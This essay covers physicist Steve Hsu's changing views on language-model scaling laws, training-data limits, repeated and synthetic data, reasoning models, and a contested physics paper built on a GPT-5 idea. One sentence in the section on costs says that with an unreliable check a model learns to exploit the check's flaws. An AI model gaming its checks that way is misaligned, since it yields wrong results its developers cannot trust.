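# Steve Hsu on scaling laws, training data limits and synthetic data for language models

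## What scaling laws say and why training text could run out

Steve Hsu is a professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, a founder of several technology companies and the host of the podcast Manifold. Since 2023 he has commented there on whether language models will keep improving as developers make them larger. He uses the models in his physics research and talks to people who build them. His forecasts include dates, so listeners can check whether they came true.

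Hsu has business interests in the answer. He and Tushar Sheth founded SuperFocus.ai in 2020. According to the DBusiness profile *SuperFocus*, the company builds assistants for insurance, finance and corporate travel on top of large language models, and keeps each client's data in a separate memory so that the assistant does not make things up. Better models help such a company, though it also sells a remedy for their faults. Hsu also has a connection to Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training and testing language models and has leading AI labs among its customers. His show notes to *State of AI, Summer 2026* include a recruitment notice for Mechanize, and in the recording Hsu (2026) reads the notice aloud and calls the people there friends. Mechanize benefits when labs need training material that the web cannot supply, so the connection is relevant to what he says about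 data. The notice now also appears on the page of a 2024 episode, so we can't tell from it when the connection began.

### From next-token prediction to a formula

A language model handles text as tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. The loss would be zero if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among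 about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

The show notes to *AI Global Odyssey*, Hsu's episode of 4 July 2024, link to only one research paper. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), describes how the loss falls with scale. They trained mostly transformers, the 2017 neural network design that today's language models use, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and training sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, which means that each doubling of an input multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95 and doubling the data by about 0.94, provided that nothing else was in short supply. Enlarging the model without adding data brought diminishing returns.

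Fitted formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. Under the 2020 law, most new computing power should go to larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens, so text did not look scarce.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that recipe. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement arose because training works best when the size of the adjustments tapers off towards the end of the run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one taper for runs of every length. This made training on less data look worse than it was. To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.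 This took about the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

They summed up their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

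The constants are less precise than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The standard error on B was more than half its value. The 2022 team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents. The correction supports the 2022 paper's main advice, because the new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the old ones implied about 70. Still, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the exponents are not necessarily universal, and even the shape of the formula may be an artefact of the fitting.

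### A worked example at 300 trillion tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If usable text stops at 300 trillion tokens, the matching model at 20 tokens per parameter has 15 trillion parameters. Training it takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14), or about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. This fits the projections of Hoffmann and colleagues, who paired a model of 10 trillion parameters with 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 operations.

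What would more text be worth at that point? The data penalty B/D^β works out as follows.

| Training tokens | Data penalty, 2022 constants | Data penalty, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 trillion | 0.019 | 0.005 |

With the 2022 constants, increasing the text tenfold from 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.017, about 1% of a total of 1.74. With the re-estimated constants, it lowers the loss by 0.006. Small differences in loss do matter, since Gopher and Chinchilla are only about 0.06 apart by the same 2022 formula, yet their MMLU scores differ by nearly eight points. But the tenfold increase would lower the loss by less than a third of that difference, and it would require ten times the compute even if the model stayed the same size. So the text would run out when adding more no longer helped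 very much. This is a long extrapolation, though, since the runs behind the formula used at most about 500 billion tokens.

### How Epoch AI counted the text

The figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI development. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published it in June 2024 in *Will we run out of data?*, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

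In the full paper, first posted in 2022 and later rewritten, Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. Pages in Common Crawl, an open web archive, averaged 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index would hold some 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each input gave about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is low quality. Based on experiments in which heavy filtering improved models, they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once.

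The 300 trillion is an "effective" stock that already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding repetition on top of it counts that benefit twice. The middle of each range implies only about 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text. The worked example above treats all 300 trillion as fresh, so it overstates the supply of distinct text.

On the demand side, they found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year and that the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. At that pace, 10 trillion becomes 300 trillion in just under four years. They gave equal weight to a second projection, which started from the compute that developers could probably afford and applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In the combined forecast, the median year for training sets to become as large as the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Training a model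 at that point would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, more than in the worked example because the paper's estimate of the stock by then is nearer 400 trillion tokens.

The date depends on how developers choose to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times that number.

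The 2022 version of the forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. The estimate grew thirtyfold in two years because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated books and papers, and that models tolerated repeated data. It could well change again as they learn more about filtering and reuse.

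Later writers have mostly kept the 2024 numbers. In a commentary on the 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, Data Stewards noted that it still mentions training text running out between 2026 and 2032. The mismatch behind the forecast also remains. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Newer research has instead focused on how much developers can get out of the text they already have.

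### Repeating the text, or enlarging the model

Epoch AI's allowance for repetition rests on Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, of up to 9 billion parameters, on text that they repeated a varying number of times. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that passed four times over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion distinct tokens once. They expressed the value of repetition as an equivalent amount of fresh text:

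D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to one pass over about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

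Newer measurements put a lower value on repeated text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run directly with runs on fresh text. On a second pass, text kept nearly all its value, with each repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. But at around 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth only half a fresh one after about five passes, where the 2023 formula gives 0.88. At that rate, five passes are worth one pass over three times as much fresh text, well below the fivefold gain at the top of Epoch AI's range. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. The 2023 formula cannot reproduce that result because it never gives repeated tokens a negative value.

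It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. The largest model in the experiments had about 2 billion parameters, and Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe. The choice of recipe matters a good deal. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that strong weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero, cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) adds the option of training several models on the same limited text and combining their predictions.

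A developer can also keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, this shrinks A/N^α towards zero and leaves B/D^β unchanged. In the worked example, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only about 0.013. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining can add at most the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of compute, after which progress levels off. The re-estimated constants give a similar limit of roughly 80-fold.

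Both figures probably make the method look better than it is. Bryant (2026) pointed out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula cannot represent overfitting, which happens when a model with too much capacity for its data learns the peculiarities of the training text and predicts new text worse. In the projections that Chai and Xiong fitted to their small models, extra compute on a fixed body of text eventually raised the loss, whether it was used for more passes over the text or for more parameters.

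### Other ways to improve a model

Villalobos and colleagues expected investment in new methods to succeed and did not forecast that progress would stop. One of these methods was synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or another program rather than a person. In 2024 they thought it was reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They also considered using private messages and closed social platforms, which might delay the shortage by about a year and a half but would seriously harm privacy.

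Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In post-training, they train it on worked examples, human preferences or checked answers to teach it to follow instructions and to reason. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues covers only pretraining, so it does not estimate the gains from post-training or extra inference compute.

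## 2023 and 2024: from confidence in larger models to doubts about the transformer

In May 2023 Manifold carried a lecture on language models that Hsu had given to theoretical physicists at Oxford. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, then the strongest model available. A physicist asked whether one broad vector space might underlie every idea people have ever had. Hsu thought so, and said that GPT-4's space was already bigger than any one person's and that there was "no limit on its vector space". He said a developer could go from vectors of about 10,000 numbers to vectors of 30,000 and look for more training data, such as the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading research journal, if it had not used that properly before.

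This was his boldest remark about scale that year, but he made it in passing while answering a question. Three months earlier he had told listeners that good text was running short.

### A wider concept space

A language model turns words and phrases into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Phrases with related meanings have vectors that are close together, and subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Hsu connected the length of these lists, or their number of dimensions, with the number of basic concepts people think in. A child who knows about a thousand Chinese characters can start to read a newspaper, and fewer than 10,000 are enough to write down any thought. On this view, a model with 10,000 dimensions roughly matches the human stock of concepts, and one with more dimensions could exceed it. When a physicist asked whether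 the figure might be an artefact of the training, Hsu said he believed it revealed the geometry of human thought.

A weakness of the argument is that engineers choose the width before training starts, so it is not a result of training. The width also does not cap the number of concepts, because a space of 10,000 dimensions has room for vastly more than 10,000 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Chinchilla beat Gopher with vectors half as long (8,192 numbers against 16,384), which also counts against focusing on width when enlarging models.

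A wider model also needs much more training text. A transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, by a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues. With the 100 layers that Hsu mentioned, a width of 10,000 gives 120 billion parameters and a width of 30,000 gives nearly 1.1 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed grows from 2.4 trillion tokens to about 22 trillion. The *Annals* has appeared since 1884. Even at a generous 3,000 pages a year and 1,000 tokens a page, its whole run comes to about 0.4 billion tokens, or one part in 50,000 of what the wider model would need. Such a journal might well make a model better at mathematics, but it would hardly add to the total amount of text.

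Hsu had theoretical reasons for his confidence. Large neural networks can approximate almost any continuous function. Training also rarely gets stuck, because that would require a point where the error curves upwards in every direction, which is extremely unlikely when there are billions of directions. Theorists have proved that training very wide networks from random settings reaches the best possible fit in a reasonable time, though Hsu warned that real models might not meet the conditions of the proof. He concluded that existing data and computing power would "easily produce superhuman capability in almost any domain". He was sure of this for narrow tasks and expected it later for general ability.

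These results concern how well a network can fit its training examples, whereas the scaling laws measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. The results therefore do not settle how much text a model needs. At the start of the lecture, Hsu named the amount of data as one of the open questions, but he did not return to it.

Hsu did not expect size alone to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. At the end of the lecture, he proposed using the language model for language, reasoning and some basic knowledge of the world, and attaching other modules for memory, planning and goals. He thought engineers more or less knew how to build each part and would need a few years to combine them well. His company's product followed this plan. It combined a large model with two smaller ones, which looked up facts in a trusted collection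 of documents and checked the answer against it. By his reading of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 still made things up in 20 to 30% of cases, while he put his system's accuracy on textbook questions at over 99%.

### Text, feedback and cost

In *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, a solo episode of Manifold from February 2023, Hsu said that model size and training spending could both grow tenfold, with models going from a hundred billion connections to a trillion, but that the supply of high-quality human text could not. He said this more than a year before Epoch AI published its 2024 estimate.

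Hsu was right that text would become a constraint, but he expected it too soon. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, a digest of an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. That is more than ten times Chinchilla's training set, and it came fourteen months after Hsu ruled out another tenfold increase. But Hsu was talking about high-quality text, and much of the growth came from web pages that developers had learned to filter better. Aschenbrenner also thought the limit was close, writing that Llama 3 had already used nearly all the useful text on the internet.

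Hsu proposed human feedback as a way around the shortage. People who use a model keep producing new text and showing where it misunderstands them, and he called this source inexhaustible. If 100 million people each typed 500 tokens a day, they would produce about 18 trillion tokens a year, more than the training set of Llama 3. But most of this text would be short, repetitive requests. The uses discussed on Manifold were also modest, such as teaching a model to keep track of context over a chain of questions. Such teaching belongs to post-training, and it is not obvious that chat logs could replace books and articles in pretraining.

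Hsu therefore predicted that large models would become a commodity that many firms sold through the cloud, and that the companies building products on top of them would hold the most valuable data because they were closest to the users. He told his listeners that he was about to launch such a company.

Hsu discussed synthetic data at Oxford without using the term. Researchers were having GPT-4 write large numbers of examples and then training open models on them. Hsu said that this transferred much of GPT-4's ability very cheaply, at least for narrow tasks, but that the copies remained weaker than the original. This method helps developers who are behind, but a leading developer has no stronger model to copy and needs synthetic text that can make a new model better than the one that wrote it. Hsu's 2023 examples don't show whether that is possible.

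In February Hsu thought that almost no purely academic group could build a leading model, since the computing alone cost tens of millions of dollars, and he suggested that governments consider paying for a national one. By the middle of the year, he said in *AI Cambrian Explosion*, a conversation with three SuperFocus engineers, that his view had "almost flipped" and that an academic group with a couple of million dollars could now do something interesting. He gave Meta much of the credit, because it had paid for an expensive training run and let everyone build on the result. One of the engineers, Jordan, added that the company Mosaic had trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about $200,000.

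Hsu also expected developers to shrink models much further without making them worse. One method stores each parameter with fewer digits, and another sets the smallest parameters to zero. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, which is small enough for a phone. He guessed that the world already had enough chips for training, that smaller models might destroy much of the demand for chips to run them, and that it might be a good time to take some profits on Nvidia shares. This guess turned out badly, as the labs went on to build far larger training clusters and reasoning models later increased the computing needed for each answer.

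Cheaper models also did little to resolve the question about scale. The open models that impressed Hsu were built on the results of Meta's large training run, so someone still had to pay for a large run.

### What the record of 2024 contains

There is much less evidence for Hsu's views in 2024. For the two episodes in which he discussed scaling, the evidence is show notes and one AI-generated abstract, not transcripts, so it lacks his own wording and most of his reasoning.

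The first episode, *AI Global Odyssey*, came out on 4 July. Hsu spent nearly twenty minutes of it on a chapter called "Scaling Laws and AGI", and linked to his own summary of Aschenbrenner's essay. According to the abstract on Pablo Stafforini's website, Hsu compared the excitement about AI to the dot-com bubble and thought its real economic impact was still minimal. He thought the models were unlikely to improve significantly in the near future. He also thought the transformer would probably reach a limit, and that real progress would require new architectures. He expected great change over the next 20 to 30 years, along a path nobody could predict.

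If the abstract is accurate, his short-term expectations had fallen far since Oxford, where he had said that existing data and computing power would easily be enough for superhuman skill. His longer-term view had changed less. In 2023 he already believed that a language model needed other parts around it, and a year later he apparently thought the core needed replacing too.

The abstract contains no reason for the limit, no date for the "near future" and no mention of training data. The reason matters because it determines what a new architecture would have to do better. If text is running short, it would have to learn more from each token. If the next training run is too expensive, it would have to learn more for each dollar. If transformers cannot carry out some kinds of reasoning at all, more text or money would not help. Aschenbrenner's essay offered a way forward that did not require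 replacing the transformer. He estimated, with wide error bars, that better post-training, longer inputs, access to tools and similar improvements had already been worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power.

*Letter from Reykjavik* (Hsu, 2024), a 35-minute episode dated 29 August, followed eight weeks later. It has an eleven-minute chapter on "Hyperscaling genAI", 75 seconds on synthetic data and about five minutes on whether the transformer is enough for AGI. The notes list the topics without his conclusions, so they are not evidence that he took a position on synthetic data in 2024, or that he answered the question about the transformer as he seems to have done in July.

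In the November episode *Letter from Shanghai*, Hsu reported on three weeks in China. According to the transcript, quoted at length in a comment on the forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, he called the American restrictions on chip exports stupid and said that they rested on a "miscalibrated estimate" of how soon AGI would arrive. Officials had thought it was just around the corner, but it did not look that way to him. This fits the July abstract, and here the words are his own. However, he was talking about chip policy and did not connect the slower timeline with text, cost or architecture.

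The same passage is in some tension with another part of the abstract, in which Hsu expected governments not to invest heavily in AI for the time being. In November he described national plans in China to build data centres, power them and make the chips for them.

### Had pretraining stalled?

That November, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were producing disappointing results. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and other leading labs were reportedly having similar trouble. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

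These reports fit the abstract's forecast of small near-term gains, at least for pretraining, but they are weaker evidence that the transformer had reached a limit. As Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, returns to scale have always diminished, so "diminishing returns" should mean returns that are worse than the known power laws predict. By the 2022 formula, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so a lab gains less from its second tenfold increase than from its first even if the law holds perfectly. The news reports described disappointing abilities, which a lab could see even if its models' loss was still falling as predicted.

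Labs also had a more ordinary reason to stop enlarging models. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4, and far better at fixing real software, but it was slow and expensive to run. Labs had spent much less on training models to reason, so an extra dollar spent there improved models more. A lab would therefore shift spending to reasoning even if pretraining still worked as well as before.

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, ten weeks after *AI Global Odyssey*, and announced its successor, o3, in December. Both were large improvements in mathematics and coding, which is difficult to reconcile with Hsu's July forecast of no significant progress soon. The gains came from post-training and more inference compute. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, with an account of how it worked. R1 was a transformer, trained largely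 by rewarding answers that a program could check. Hsu therefore had reason to think that something besides larger pretraining runs was necessary, but the gains did not come from a new architecture or from the human feedback that he had expected in 2023 to drive the next advance.

Some researchers still doubt the architecture. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The sceptics described in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) disagree about what is wrong. Some believe the structure of language models will never let them represent the world as people do, and others blame the way developers train them. The success of o1 and R1 shows how much a change in training could still improve the old design. It cannot rule out a later limit, and the July abstract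 gives no date for the limit Hsu expected.

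## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models judged by mathematics and physics

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the method behind R1, starts with a pretrained model and problems whose solutions a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including the intermediate steps. The program checks the results, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the steps in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones. Over many rounds, the model learns habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as going back over a step that looks wrong.

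This gives a lab two new uses for computing power. It can run more rounds of reinforcement learning, or let the finished model write a longer chain of steps for each question. Neither requires more text from the web, so if reasoning models could keep improving in these ways, the shortage of text that Hsu warned about in 2023 would matter much less.

### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

Hsu doubted that they could, and in spring 2025 he asked two guests about it. One was Misha Laskin, a physicist who had worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models (Manifold, *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai*, 2025). Hsu told him that, going by the Chinchilla results, labs would run out of data before computing power. Laskin thought this was roughly correct and said that several labs had already seen diminishing returns from pretraining.

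Hsu thought that reinforcement learning makes a model behave more usefully without making the underlying model much stronger. Laskin agreed about breadth, because the variety of the internet is very hard to recreate. But he thought that in mathematics and coding the model learned things it had not known after pretraining. It finds a good strategy by chance, and training reinforces it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found strategies unknown to human players this way, though Laskin conceded that no language model had yet done anything comparable.

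Hsu and Laskin also disagreed about a chart in DeepSeek's paper on R1, in which scores on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose quickly during training and then levelled off. Hsu took this as a sign that more reinforcement learning would achieve little without a better base model. Laskin replied that such curves are usually log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. A log-linear curve also looks almost flat towards the end if the training steps are evenly spaced, so the chart alone cannot show who was right. Even if Laskin was, each further gain of the same size would require ten times as much training as the one before.

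Hsu went further in the episode of 22 May 2025 with Zihan Wang, a doctoral student who had interned at DeepSeek. Hsu said that nobody knew how to make pretraining another order of magnitude better and that GPT-4.5 was not really better than GPT-4. He was sceptical that reasoning alone would lead to AGI. Wang thought the data were sufficient, since GPT had already been trained on more text than any person reads in a lifetime. He wondered whether training a larger model on the same text would raise the limit on performance, and called this worth exploring but very expensive. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that the gain in prediction would be small, but it does not cover how much reinforcement learning could then improve the larger model.

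Hsu's best evidence was a result called LIMO. Researchers in Shanghai fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on only about a thousand carefully made worked examples, and it became very good at mathematics. They concluded that the ability was already in the model and needed only the right examples to bring it out, which Hsu found very plausible. The result fits his idea of a ceiling, but it does not rule out that much longer training could add abilities too.

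At the time, neither physicist had got a model to produce original research. Hsu complained that the models repeated the consensus in the literature and, unlike a graduate student, could not learn from a correction. Laskin had asked one to reproduce his doctoral thesis, which involved three quantities of increasing difficulty. The model derived the two that are in textbooks but failed on the third, which was his own discovery.

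### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

Seven months later Hsu wrote a paper whose main idea, by his account, came from GPT-5. *Physics Letters B* accepted it after peer review. *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes how he worked. He first tested several models on his 2014 paper about nonlinear quantum mechanics, and GPT-5 summarised it perfectly. When he pursued the subject, GPT-5 proposed a new approach and wrote the equations that became the core of the new paper. From then on, he had one model instance generate each research step and separate instances look for errors in it. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max for this, and checked the results himself.

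In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri writes that Hsu gave GPT-5 a big hint by telling it to consider the quantum state of the whole field. Kajuri thought the approach GPT-5 suggested was a natural way to do this, but found the next step clever and apparently new.

The paper asks whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics can be consistent with relativity. In the ordinary Schrödinger equation, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes, does not depend on the system's current state. A nonlinear theory adds a term that does. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments, and a consistent theory must give the same predictions for all of them. In the approach that GPT-5 proposed, named after the physicists Tomonaga and Schwinger, one pushes a slice forward at a single point at a time. If no light signal can connect points x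 and y, pushing at x and then y must have the same result as pushing at y and then x. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, derives the condition for this:

[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_y N_x − δ_x N_y) = 0

H is the ordinary Hamiltonian density, N_x is the added term at x, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The bracket [A, B] means AB − BA, which is zero when the order of the two operations makes no difference. δ_y N_x is the change in the added term at x caused by a push at y.

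Hsu applied the condition to three theories. Two failed, and in both the added term at one point depends on the field at other points. The third, a local version of a proposal by Steven Weinberg, passed as long as operators at points like x and y commute, meaning their brackets are zero. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property, so the local theory might fail too.

### The objections and Hsu's reply

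Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, rejected that last step. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) shows that the evolution still acts on the field operators as usual and leaves their brackets unchanged. Diósi also found that Hsu had let both the state and the fields evolve, so the two changes cancelled and a quantity that should vary with time stayed constant. With the standard treatment, the local theory satisfies the condition. Such a theory may still permit faster-than-light signals, but Diósi points out that this is a separate defect.

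Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is linear. Kajuri illustrates this with a linear theory that would fail the condition because it is nonlocal. According to Oppenheim, Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the correct criterion 35 years earlier. Oppenheim's first response, the blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), concluded that the AI had redone existing work and taken it in the wrong direction.

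Kajuri was less critical and thought the condition could still help to exclude some theories, including a 2021 model designed to prevent signals faster than light. But he objected that GPT-5 had missed a 1994 result by Torre and Varadarajan, which showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down in more than two dimensions even for the simplest field. Hsu replied in the comments that the 1994 result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns tiny local pushes, which could fail to agree for a different reason. This is a reasonable answer to Kajuri, who had left open whether the condition could be rescued, but it does not address the objections of Diósi and Oppenheim.

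In summer 2026 Hsu still believed the paper was "all correct" and thought many people had reacted badly because AI was involved. AI's involvement can't explain Diósi's comment, which deals only with the physics.

The show notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, the podcast episode about the paper, compare the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague". The paper's history supports "unreliable" at least as well as "brilliant". GPT-5 supplied a usable idea, but the checking models, Hsu and the journal's referees all let through an argument that Diósi showed to be wrong. It is unclear whether a model or Hsu introduced the mistake, since the argument relies partly on his 2014 paper. It is also hard to tell how much of the work the models did. The paper's acknowledgement mentions AI mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work, and Hsu did not disclose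 where the main idea came from until the journal had accepted the paper. *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's worry that other papers would get through peer review because they look technically correct.

### Better answers at a higher price

In episode 102, released on 1 January 2026, Hsu said that most people who judged AI had seen only its first answer to a prompt. Lin Yang of UCLA had used ordinary commercial models as generators and verifiers to get correct proofs for five of the six problems at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad. On their own, the same models typically solved about one. Hsu expected ordinary models to catch up during 2026, and warned that the best results might take ten or even a hundred times as many tokens as a typical answer.

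The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had argued in October 2025 that most of the gain from reasoning models comes from using more compute at inference. In one comparison, reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but letting the model write chains of steps about 30 times as long produced a much larger improvement. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising an AIME score from about 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

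Labs could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much adds only about 9% to the total training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. He concluded that further gains would have to come mostly from longer answers, which raise the cost of each use of the model. His estimates are rough because they rely heavily on one exam and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original charts.

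One reply is that answers requiring heavy computation can become training data. A lab can let a model work on problems at length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to find such solutions more directly, so the heavy computation is needed only once. In March 2025, Laskin described reinforcement learning in much the same way, as generating synthetic data and using verification to separate the good from the bad. The method works only if the check is reliable, because otherwise the model learns to exploit the check's flaws.

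Hsu gave DeepSeek's V3.2 Speciale as an example of a model catching up, since it reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad without separate generators and verifiers. But it also uses a very large number of tokens, so it is weak evidence that the computation required falls. The amount of computation matters less in research mathematics anyway, because each proof only has to be found once.

### The forecast for 2026

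Hsu ended episode 102 by predicting that progress would remain rapid in 2026, even though labs could not easily get ten times more pretraining data. He said he would not be surprised if by December the models were extremely good at mathematics, physics and other sciences, and possibly at analysing legal documents and financial statements. He was much more optimistic than he had been the previous May, when he had expressed doubts, although he was now talking about particular skills and not about AGI.

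Hsu's starting point was *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which reported four new mathematical results in November 2025 and called them "modest in scope". By February 2026 models were contributing more to physics. The Harvard Gazette (2026) described a problem for which GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Four physicists, one of them employed by OpenAI, then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. In *Vibe physics*, published on Anthropic's website, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) reports supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation that would usually have taken a year. It took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens.

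In his summer 2026 episode, Hsu said that the situation had changed drastically in the six to nine months since his own paper. AI had helped to produce many important results in mathematics and theoretical physics, and had produced some almost entirely. By his account, the forecast for those two fields was on course by mid-year. Most researchers he knew used the models every day to check calculations and review the literature, and occasionally for new ideas. He attributed the progress mainly to post-training. He said the models still made mistakes that could waste a lot of time, and he placed them slightly below the very best human researchers. He expected them to become as useful to a senior professor as a very good graduate student or postdoc, and knew of departments that had discussed admitting fewer doctoral students.

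His main reservation was about originality. A model trained on the literature of two distant fields can combine their methods, which amazes a specialist in only one of them. Once experts from both fields have studied the result, it may look like a straightforward combination. Hsu thought this was true of the most celebrated result a model had found on its own, which concerned Erdős's unit distance conjecture. He said a model was clearly not as good as the best mathematicians until it produced something completely new. But he sympathised with the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that people, too, mostly recombine ideas, sometimes without remembering where they met them. If that is right, a model that only recombines ideas could still do most of what mathematicians do.

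### Could a team of agents do something new?

Hsu's boldest suggestion that summer was that large teams of agents might go through a "phase transition". An agent here is a model instance with its own role, such as proposing ideas, checking them or supervising others. He based this suggestion on an observation by the physicist Philip Anderson, that huge numbers of atoms behave in ways no one would expect from the properties of one atom. A thousand agents working together for a long time might likewise do whole classes of tasks that no single model can. Hsu also compared them to the Manhattan Project, which needed theorists, engineers and experimenters.

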